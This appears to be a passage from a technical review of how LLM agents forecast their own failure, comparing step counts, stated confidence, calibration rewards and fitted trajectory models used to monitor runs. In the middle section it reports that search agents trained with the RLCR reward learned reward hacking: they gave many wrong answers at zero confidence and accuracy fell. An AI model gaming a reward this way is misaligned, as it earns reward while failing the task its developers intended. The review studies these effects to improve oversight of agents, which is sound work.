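Gemini's results on HotpotQA were the reverse of those on ALFWorld. Step count had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, while Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs significantly better. But the forecasts were overconfident at every step and badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248, about twice that of the weaker Qwen model on the same questions.

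Lin and colleagues ran the long task only on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, not on frontier models, so the experiments can't show whether a frontier agent's forecasts would do better than step count over 50 steps. Llama's results are also missing 3 of 16 batches, each with 32 runs, because Lin and colleagues lost the whole batch whenever the simulator's planning software took more than two minutes to respond.

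### How long successes and failures run

An ALFWorld run normally ends when the agent completes the chore or reaches the step limit. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that Llama's successful runs took about 13 steps on average and its failed runs about 50. A run that is still going at step 40 is therefore very likely to fail. Step count also reflects the difficulty of the chore. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

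On HotpotQA, an agent usually fails by giving a wrong answer, which takes no longer than giving a right one. Of the 300 Qwen runs, 201 had exactly three steps. About 46 of these failed, nearly half of all the failures, but most successes also had three steps. Only 12 runs never produced an answer. Gemini's runs were even shorter, at 2.7 steps on average, which left hardly any variation in step count from which to predict failure.

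Step count is thus a good signal when failing agents keep going and a poor one when they stop with a wrong result. Many real tasks allow both kinds of failure. A coding agent can run out of steps or submit a broken patch after a short, apparently normal run.

Even on ALFWorld, step count's AUROC of 0.76 overstates its value as an early warning. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50, and someone picks a step at random from each. The step from the failed run has the higher number in 89% of pairs and the same number in 2%, so AUROC is 0.90. But the two runs have the same count at each of the first 10 steps, so the count, like reasoning length, can't help anyone decide which run to stop.

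*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured this effect in tests that included ALFWorld. Across all steps pooled together, step count ranked steps better than stated confidence did, but step count's AUROC fell to 0.50 early in the runs. Stated confidence, which can differ between two runs at the same step, still carried some information there. Of the early steps where an agent without special training was most confident (the top 10%), 49% came from runs that succeeded, against a base rate of 20%.

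Pooling also helps explain Llama's below-chance AUROC of 0.293. Its average forecast was no more than about 0.62 over the first ten steps and at least 0.83 over the last ten, when almost every remaining run was going to fail. Many of its highest forecasts therefore came from the final steps of failing runs. A fixed confidence floor of 0.7 would have stopped many runs near the start, when about a third of them were going to succeed, and let many failing runs continue at step 45. But the AUROC doesn't show that the more confident of two Llama runs at the same step was more likely to fail.

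Mid-run confidence is more informative on some tasks than on others. Li and colleagues, whose halfway signals did poorly on web research, also tested three models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. There, confidence stated halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Their explanation is that a web search changes nothing, so an agent can drop one line of inquiry and start another, whereas shell commands change files and commit the agent to its earlier choices. In support of this, agents changed direction much less often on TerminalBench than on BrowseComp.

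### Final length is known only after the run

An operator with a log of finished runs can easily compare their lengths with their outcomes. The relationship may look very strong, but the operator can't use much of it while a run is still going.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a second baseline, which used the run's final length as well as its progress. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. For Llama on ALFWorld, it rose by about 0.22, to nearly 0.99, because an agent whose run stopped before step 50 had almost certainly completed the chore, so the outcome could usually be inferred from the final length. On HotpotQA, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of runs that reached the six-step limit, partly because many of those never gave an answer.

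At step 8, a monitor doesn't have the run's final length, which could be 12 steps or 50. It can only use the success rate of past runs that reached step 8. The next table uses this kind of information to estimate how a 20-step cap would affect the ALFWorld runs, assuming that every failed run lasted at least 20 steps.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped at step 20 | 347 of 512 | 311 of 416 |
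| Stopped runs that would have succeeded | 98 (28%) | 27 (9%) |
| Share of all successes lost | 37% | 20% |

For Llama, the cap would be fairly accurate, since 91% of the stopped runs would have failed, compared with 68% of all runs. For Qwen, it would stop more than a third of the runs that would have succeeded. Final length separates successes from failures almost perfectly for both models, so analyzing logs by final length would not reveal this difference. Choosing a cap also requires weighing the saved steps against the lost successes.

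The step limit also partly causes the link between length and failure. Some runs that failed at step 50 might have succeeded with 80 steps. If an operator then introduces a cap of 20, every run that reaches it will be logged as a failure, but only because the cap ended it.

Studies of finished runs need the same caution. Bouchard and Chauhan use total agent turns and total tool calls as simple baselines for customer-service tasks, but a live monitor would not have either total. Results "halfway through" a run also depend on its final length, so a live monitor could not tell when to make that check.

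### Multiplying confidence over steps

Step confidence seems to offer a way to forecast the whole run. If an agent is 95% sure of each of 20 steps, and the run succeeds only if every step does, multiplying gives

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

This calculation is correct only if 95% is the chance that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones have*. For a run of $T$ steps, the exact rule is

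$$\Pr(\text{all succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

Calibrated step confidence doesn't guarantee that condition. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary agents, each taking two steps with a stated confidence of 0.5 in each step. One toss of a fair coin decides whether an agent's steps succeed. The first agent's steps both succeed on heads and fail on tails. The second agent's first step succeeds only on heads, and its second only on tails. Every step succeeds half the time, so both agents' step confidence is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the step confidences gives each agent a 0.25 estimated chance of completing both steps. But the first agent completes both half the time, and the second never does.

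For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a step's outcome, $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, which is 0.5 for a fair coin. The coin example gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when $\rho = 1$ and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 when $\rho = -1$, so two step scores of 0.5 are compatible with any result from 0 to 0.5.

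ALFWorld makes it possible to measure this in real runs because its planner can find a way to finish the chore from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as an error if it made the planner's remaining plan longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, they multiplied the average success rates of the individual steps and compared the product with the actual share of runs that had no errors.

| Number of steps | Product of step success rates | Actual share without an error |
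|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

At 50 steps, multiplying the per-step probabilities gave only half the true share of runs without an error. Errors tended to occur in the same runs, so more runs had none than if errors had been independent. The correlation was small when only backward steps counted as errors, and much larger under stricter definitions, such as requiring every step to bring the agent closer to its goal. These figures describe runs without a backward step, which could still fail if the agent wandered without getting any closer.

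The calculation used measured success rates, but an operator would have to multiply the agent's stated confidence, which adds another source of error. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four grade-school math problems in one conversation and got all four right in 42% of the chains. Multiplying its actual success rates gives 37%, which is slightly too low, while multiplying its stated confidence gives 84%. Overconfidence on each problem therefore caused far more error than the correlation between problems. On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident in their steps, so an operator can't assume that the product will always be wrong in the same direction.

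A running product of stated confidences also behaves much like a step count, because it shrinks every time the agent states a confidence below 1. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, the product had an AUROC of 0.732, statistically indistinguishable from step count's 0.755. For Llama, it was clearly worse than step count, at 0.662. If an agent states 0.95 at every step, a floor of 0.5 on the running product stops it at step 14 regardless of what it is doing, which a 14-step cap would also do without asking for confidence.

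### Forecasts become too high late in the run

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the success forecasts were too high or too low at different points. For each step $t$, they took the difference

$$g(t) = \text{mean forecast at step } t - \text{success rate of runs that reach step } t$$

A positive value means overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" in the table means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten.

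| Model and task | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became much more overconfident toward the end, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. The two Qwen models' early forecasts were too low. A single ECE for the whole run obscures this change because it groups forecasts of the same size together, so the early and late errors partly cancel.

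An agent can become more overconfident during a task without raising its forecast. Suppose half of all runs succeed and an agent forecasts 50% throughout. This is accurate at step 1, but by step 40 most successful runs have finished, and few of the runs still going will succeed. To stay calibrated, the agent would have to lower its forecast simply because it was still working. On HotpotQA, Qwen's average forecast fell from 84% at the third step to 45% at the sixth, but the success rate fell further, from 68% to 13%. On ALFWorld, Llama's forecasts rose while its chance of success fell.

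This may be one reason the average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 ended below its success rate in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests. They made their checks at fixed fractions of each run, so runs that eventually succeeded stayed in the average throughout.

Even if agents are overconfident late in a run, their final confidence can still rank runs well. In Li and colleagues' web-research tests, final confidence in successful runs was 15 percentage points above its average over the first 70% of the run, while in failed runs it was 6 points below. Those agents usually ended by giving an answer, which they could assess, whereas an ALFWorld agent that runs out of steps has no finished result to assess.

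In web research, the agent's stated confidence became informative only after the agent had settled on a direction. Before its last change of approach, the correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15, and five steps afterward it had reached 0.3 to 0.5. This pattern is only partly useful for live monitoring, because there is no way to know during a run whether a change of approach will be the last.

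Step confidence on ALFWorld was too low, whereas the success forecasts were too high. For Qwen3.5-9B, step confidence was 0.23 below the actual rate of correct steps early in a run and 0.31 below it near the end, when the model's success forecasts were far too high. An operator who collects both scores has to check their calibration separately, and a minimum score that suits one may be useless for the other.

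### The first error comes early

The planner's plan length also shows when each ALFWorld run first went backward and what happened afterward.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average step confidence at first error | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Runs that later made up the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
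| Runs that succeeded in the end | 10% | 8% |

In a run of 50 steps, the average first error would come at about step 18 for Qwen and step 10 for Llama. Step confidence gave little warning of these errors. Llama's confidence at its first error was about the same as usual. Qwen's was higher than its typical confidence over the first ten steps, which was only about 0.75 by Lin and colleagues' averages. A minimum step confidence of 0.8 would therefore have missed a typical first error while stopping some correct steps.

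Most of the agents recovered the progress they had lost, but at most one run in ten went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on recovery, which left too few to finish. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the chore. Agents probably make more errors on hard chores and would also fail them more often without those errors. Giving the agents extra steps after an error would test Lin and colleagues' explanation directly.

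Backward steps don't account for every failure either. Based on the published figures, about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed runs contained none. A monitor that detected every backward step would still miss more than a quarter of the failures.

Studies of other tasks also place the decisive mistakes well before the end. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates how the chance of success changed during 47 failed coding runs and treats the step with the largest drop as decisive. That step came a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return came a median of six steps later, but in a quarter of the runs the gap was 30 steps or more, which left plenty of time to step in. In 40 of the 47 runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent's first edit. In the other seven, the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a patch that didn't fix the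 problem.

Recovery may be more common outside ALFWorld. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), judge models identified a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and about 30% of those runs still solved the task. The agent kept acting without correcting the mistake in 73% of the runs, but its reasoning never mentioned the mistake in only 39%. So in at least a third of the runs, the agent mentioned the mistake but didn't correct it. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch some of these cases even when a confidence score and a step count both miss them.

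The first visible error doesn't always cause the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced faults through 95 failed runs and sometimes placed the origin of the failure later than existing labels did. In most of those cases, the labeled step was a real error, but the agents had repaired it and a later fault caused the failure. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed. The origin is also hard to locate, since the study's findings fell within one step of the existing labels in only 45% of the long runs. First-error statistics are therefore good evidence that trouble starts early, but weaker evidence about which step an operator should have stopped.

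### What a late alarm can still do

Suppose an operator uses a step cap of 40 as an alarm for the ALFWorld agents. The alarm would usually be right, because few of the runs still going at that point would succeed. But for Llama, it would come about 30 steps after a typical first error and leave only 10 steps before the limit. Llama's successful runs took about 13 steps from the start, so even a corrected agent would often have too little time to finish.

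The operator could still stop paying for a run that is likely to fail, or restart it with a new step budget. Restarting worked well in Li and colleagues' web-research experiments, where a failed attempt left nothing to clean up. But an agent that has changed files or sent messages may leave damage that a restart doesn't undo, and a late alarm doesn't prevent that damage.

Catching the problem earlier requires a signal that changes when the mistake happens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise found that first errors came early and that the steps of a failing run looked normal individually. It recommends checking the result of each step wherever a reliable test or an easy consistency check is available. Some checks can be very simple, such as testing whether the software can read the agent's action. In 21% of the study's runs, the agent wrote at least one action that the software could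 not read, and this happened more often on longer tasks.

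## Training and fitting better confidence estimates for agents

Another way to get better warnings is to improve the confidence score itself. Developers who can change a model's weights can train it to state more accurate probabilities. Operators without that access can fit a small statistical model to records of the agent's runs. Both approaches have greatly reduced calibration error but improved ranking much less.

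### A reward for stating the true probability

Reinforcement learning often gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect. Developers can make the reward depend on confidence by using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the true probability.

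The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As a reward for a stated confidence $c$ and an outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), it becomes

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Suppose the true chance of success is $p$. A success costs the model $(1-c)^2$ and a failure costs it $c^2$, so the average cost is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

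The choice of $c$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $c = p$. If the chance of success is 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.3, 0.70 for stating 0, and 0.43 for stating 0.9. The square is necessary because, with a reward of $1 - |c - Y|$, the model would get the highest average reward by stating 0 whenever failure was more likely than success.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this rule with the usual reward for a right answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is the forerunner of the later work on agents. Its reward is

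$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

Under this reward, a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A calibrated answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, does not guarantee this because its penalties have no limit. Combined with the same reward for a right answer, it would give an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right an average of −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

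Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always know the answer. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On six other datasets, ECE was much lower than with ordinary training (0.21 instead of 0.46) but still high.

The reward mattered more than asking the model to reflect. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of that model's answers ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72. On the other datasets, token probabilities reached only 0.60, while RLCR reached 0.68.

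### Confidence after a search and after running code

The models in those experiments had no tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that using a tool can make a model more or less overconfident, depending on the tool. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for competition mathematics. For each tool, they compared an agent that was only given instructions for using it with one trained to use it through reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers and did not take confidence into account.

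The table shows each version's average stated confidence in its wrong answers. For each dataset, it includes only the questions that all three versions got wrong, so the versions are compared on the same questions.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool, instructions only | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
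| MATH-500 | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Using search made agents more confident in wrong answers, while running code made them less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may take a passage that shares words with the question as support for its answer.

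In one example, the question was when Bombay became Mumbai, and the benchmark's answer was 1995. Without a tool, the model answered May 1, 1996, with 80% confidence. The search tool returned conflicting passages, one dating the change to November 1995 and another to March 6, 1996. The agent chose the second date, with 95% confidence before training and 100% after.

Code made the agent less overconfident, but the agent was still not well calibrated. Its average confidence in wrong answers never fell below 0.87, so many of them would still pass a confidence floor of 0.8. With instructions alone, confidence in wrong answers was almost the same for both tools, between 0.90 and 0.92. The opposite trends at that stage come from different starting points, and the two kinds of agent diverged only after training.

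The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject matter, because the search agents answered only factual questions and the code agents only mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B, tested without the training stage, showed smaller changes in the same directions. Search raised its confidence in wrong answers by 0.01 to 0.02, and code lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

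Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. Most of these experiments used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of live web search. They tried the RLCR reward, a version that reduces the Brier penalty to a third, and a new reward that they call the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR):

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1 - (1-c)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 c^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

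In the main experiments, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were both 0.5. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. Under RLCR, by contrast, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when confidence is zero.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR (full Brier penalty) | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
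| One third of the Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

RLCR produced by far the best confidence scores, but its agent answered 223 of 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 431 for the agent trained on accuracy alone. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned reward without doing what the designers wanted. A wrong answer with zero confidence is not penalized, and an agent that gives many of them has very accurate confidence scores.

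RLCR still rewards trying to answer correctly more than giving up, but only slightly when questions are hard. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on average, compared with 0 for giving up. With MSCR, the same attempt earns 0.22. The small difference under RLCR could explain why the agents stopped trying, although the experiment doesn't show that they gave wrong answers deliberately.

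The comparison between the last two rows is weaker evidence about reward design than it seems. With both coefficients at 0.5, MSCR is exactly 1.5 times the reward with a third of the Brier penalty. GRPO, the training method, divides differences in reward by their spread within each group of attempts, so the constant factor largely cancels out. The two rewards should therefore train nearly the same agent, apart from a separate penalty for badly formatted replies. Accuracy on HotpotQA still differed by 4 percentage points for the 7B model, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

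The trained scores also seem to have become close to yes-or-no verdicts. If an agent states only 0 or 1, its ECE and Brier score are equal, because both are the share of wrong verdicts. For the 3B and 4B agents with MSCR, the two measures differed by no more than 0.003 on all three datasets. In the Mumbai example, the MSCR agent searched a second time, gave the same wrong date as before, and stated a confidence of 0.

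If the 3B agent's scores were all 0 or 1, its accuracy, ECE and AUROC on Natural Questions imply that it stated full confidence in roughly 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A confidence floor would therefore stop about two thirds of the wrong answers and more than a quarter of the right ones. Moving the floor from 0.5 to 0.9 would change almost nothing, so the operator could not make the rule stricter or more lenient.

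### Search agents in new settings

Xuan and colleagues switched the search agents from the Wikipedia copy to a commercial web-search service and tested them, without further training, on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The table compares MSCR with training on accuracy alone.

| Model | ECE, accuracy only | ECE, MSCR | AUROC, accuracy only | AUROC, MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
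| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Calibration improved for all four models, but ranking got worse for the 7B and 4B agents. An operator who uses the score to decide which answers to review first would have been better off with the original versions of those two.

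ECE was even more misleading on much harder questions. On WebWalkerQA, where answers require browsing through websites, the 3B agent's ECE fell from 0.87 to 0.03. But the agent got only 3% of the questions right, so always stating zero confidence would also have given an ECE of 0.03. Its AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing. The agent had learned to expect failure, which is useful for deciding whether to give it such questions, but its scores could not distinguish the few right answers from the wrong ones.

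Xuan and colleagues also applied MSCR to a mathematics agent with a code interpreter. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 with no loss of accuracy, but AUROC rose only from 0.62 to 0.64. On AIME 2025, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.70, while ECE remained very high at 0.52. These agents were newly trained on mathematics problems, so the results show that the reward works with another tool, but not whether calibration learned from search carries over to mathematics.

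### A simple model fitted to whole runs

Training of this kind is impossible for an operator who rents a closed model. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead estimate the chance of success from the token probabilities that the agent leaves behind. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, turns each finished run into 48 numbers in four groups:

| Group | Number of features | What they measure | Example |
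|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How token confidence changes between and within steps | Largest drop from one step to the next |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | Average token confidence in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How even or erratic the values are | Average spread of token confidence within a step |
| Structure | 5 | The length and shape of the run | Number of steps, average tokens per step |

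A logistic regression, which Lin and colleagues also fitted to step count, then turns the features into a probability. The researchers fit a weight for each feature using runs with known outcomes, and an operator can read these weights to see which features raised or lowered a score. One version of the method keeps all 48 features, while the other drops those that add little, leaving between 5 and 23 on average, depending on the benchmark. With only 100 to 400 runs to learn from, this simple model had lower and steadier error than neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input.

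The eight benchmarks were SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA for factual questions; MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam for difficult reasoning; and GAIA for longer tasks with several tools. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used up to 500 tasks from each, mostly with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample.

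The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the smaller version of the fitted model on the three benchmarks the researchers chose as representative.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, fitted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by more than 90%, but ranking hardly changed. The fitted model had mainly learned that the agent usually fails this exam. In one example, the agent gave the wrong frequency for the last note of a German folk song. The fitted model lowered the agent's token confidence in the last step from 0.97 to 0.05, but a low score is right for most runs on this exam.

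Across all eight benchmarks, the AUROC of the smaller version ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu pooled the runs from every benchmark except GAIA, the full set of features reached 0.84, higher than on any single benchmark. The five structure features alone, which measure only steps and tokens, reached 0.78. Pooling makes ranking easier because success rates differ widely between benchmarks, so a score can do well just by separating runs that resemble MATH-500 problems from those that resemble Humanity's Last Exam questions.

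The method adds only a few milliseconds of computing per run, but it needs the token probabilities from every step, which many commercial models don't provide. As tested, it also needs the complete run, so it can help an operator decide whether to accept a result but not whether to stop an agent halfway. The researchers suggest fitting versions to unfinished runs but did not test any.

### Ranking transfers better than calibration

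Zhang, Xiong and Wu tested whether a model fitted on one benchmark works on another. The last row of the table shows the reverse of the transfer above it.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE | ECE if fitted there | AUROC | AUROC if fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
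| Humanity's Last Exam | MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The model fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted on that exam, but its probabilities were badly wrong. Zhang, Xiong and Wu attribute this to differences in reasoning between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Different success rates probably matter too, since a model fitted on an exam that the agent usually fails will predict low probabilities of success elsewhere, and one fitted on easier questions will predict high ones. Similarly, Althoubi's formulas for single answers mostly kept their ranking ability across model families but not their calibration.

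An operator can correct this kind of error with a modest number of labeled runs from the new task, but recalibration can't make the scores rank successful runs above failed ones if they don't already. Without those labeled runs, a confidence floor of 0.8 set on one task may have a completely different effect on another.

Fitting the model on a wider range of tasks helped calibration. A version fitted on the other seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.12 on GAIA, slightly better than the 0.14 of a model fitted on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.69. GAIA supplied only 165 runs, which made it hard to fit a good model on GAIA alone.

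### Training every forecast on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara, a researcher at SAP, trained agents to forecast success while they were still working. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an action and then stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed. The Brier reward compared each forecast with the run's final outcome, the same comparison Lin and colleagues used to grade forecasts. This avoids having to judge each action, which is difficult when a task has many possible solutions.

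In the first experiments, the agent learned offline from recorded runs and did not act. The recordings came from ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (text adventures), and WebShop (a simulated online store). The table gives AUROC over all steps in new recordings.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success forecast before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Success forecast after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
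| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Forecast after training, with step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

The forecasts improved in all three environments. After training, success was about 4.3 times as common as average among the 10% of steps with the highest forecasts, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. The WebShop result is the least certain because the test recordings included only about 20 successful steps.

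Part of the gain came from the agent learning to write a forecast at all. The untrained agent often left the forecast out, and Hathidara counted each missing one as 0.5, which pushes AUROC toward chance. On the steps where the untrained agent did write a forecast, its AUROC was 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld. Compared with those scores, training added about 0.07 and 0.10, much less than the first two rows suggest.

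The third row is a more serious qualification, because a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output ranked steps better than the trained forecasts did on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Like the step-count baseline of Lin and colleagues, the formula benefits from failing runs lasting longer. The trained agent could have achieved much of its AUROC just by lowering its forecast as the run went on.

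Hathidara tested what else the agent had learned by removing the part of each forecast that step number and length could predict. The remainder still had an AUROC between 0.626 and 0.811, compared with 0.479 to 0.534 for the untrained agent. Training therefore added some information that an operator can't get by counting steps and tokens.

Much of that information was already available from token entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was between possible next words. Token entropy had a higher AUROC on ALFWorld before training than the forecasts had afterward. With step number and length removed, it scored 0.707 on ALFWorld, 0.586 on TextWorld and 0.810 on WebShop, so the trained forecasts were clearly better only on TextWorld. The forecasts are more convenient for people who can't see token probabilities, but people who can train the model can usually see those too.

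The form of the reward made little difference to ranking. On WebShop, six reward formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, and the differences could be due to chance. One of the six was the absolute-error reward, which is not a proper scoring rule, so an improper rule can also produce a good ranking.

### Low calibration error in a live agent

Hathidara also trained the agent while it was acting in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each chore and four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent's success rate stayed close to 20%.

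Most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. About 20% of runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failing runs were much longer. Training lowered the average forecast from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Forecasting 0.057 at every step would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of $0.057 \times 0.943 = 0.054$. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so even the best was only moderately better than this constant forecast, and the worst was no better.

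The first three steps are a fairer test because step number does not predict the outcome there. AUROC over these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent that Hathidara trained only to write its forecast in the right format reached 0.71, so most of the gain came from the calibration reward. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest forecasts, 56% to 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

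Within that top tenth, however, a higher forecast did not reliably mean a better chance of success. Hathidara recommends treating high forecasts as a single band, so an operator should not assume that a forecast of 0.95 is safer than one of 0.85.

### Recognizing a hard task or a failing attempt

A forecast can rank runs well without containing any information about how a particular run is going. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy chore and one of six attempts at a hard one. It states a confidence of 0.83 throughout every easy attempt and 0.17 throughout every hard one.

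These forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. The six successes and six failures form 36 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 25 pairs, the same forecast in 10 and the lower forecast in one. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 30/36, or 0.83. But among attempts at the same chore, every success ties with every failure, so AUROC is 0.5. Stopping attempts with forecasts below 0.5 would allow the failed attempt at the easy chore and stop the one successful attempt at the hard one.

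Hathidara separated the two abilities by calculating AUROC in different ways. The between-task version scores every step of a task with the task's average forecast, so it measures only whether the agent recognizes which tasks are hard. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A stricter variant compares them only at the same step number.

In the first three steps on ALFWorld, between-task AUROC was already 0.83 before training and rose to between 0.85 and 0.90, but the increase was statistically significant for only one of the four rewards. Within-task AUROC, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test, was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterward, and none of the trained agents passed. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, which a direct comparison required. On those tasks, within-task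 AUROC fell slightly for all four rewards, but none of the changes was significant. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Training mainly helped the agent recognize hard tasks sooner. Before training, with randomness switched off, its first-step forecast was exactly 0.50 on all 64 tasks in one test. After training, first-step AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70, before the agent had seen the result of any action. Among attempts at the same task, first-step forecasts were still no better than chance.

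The training method may explain this. When all six attempts at a task have the same outcome, the reward pushes every forecast for that task in the same direction, and the agent learns about the task as a whole. It can learn to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks with mixed outcomes. The offline recordings contained one run per task, so the agent could not compare attempts at the same task.

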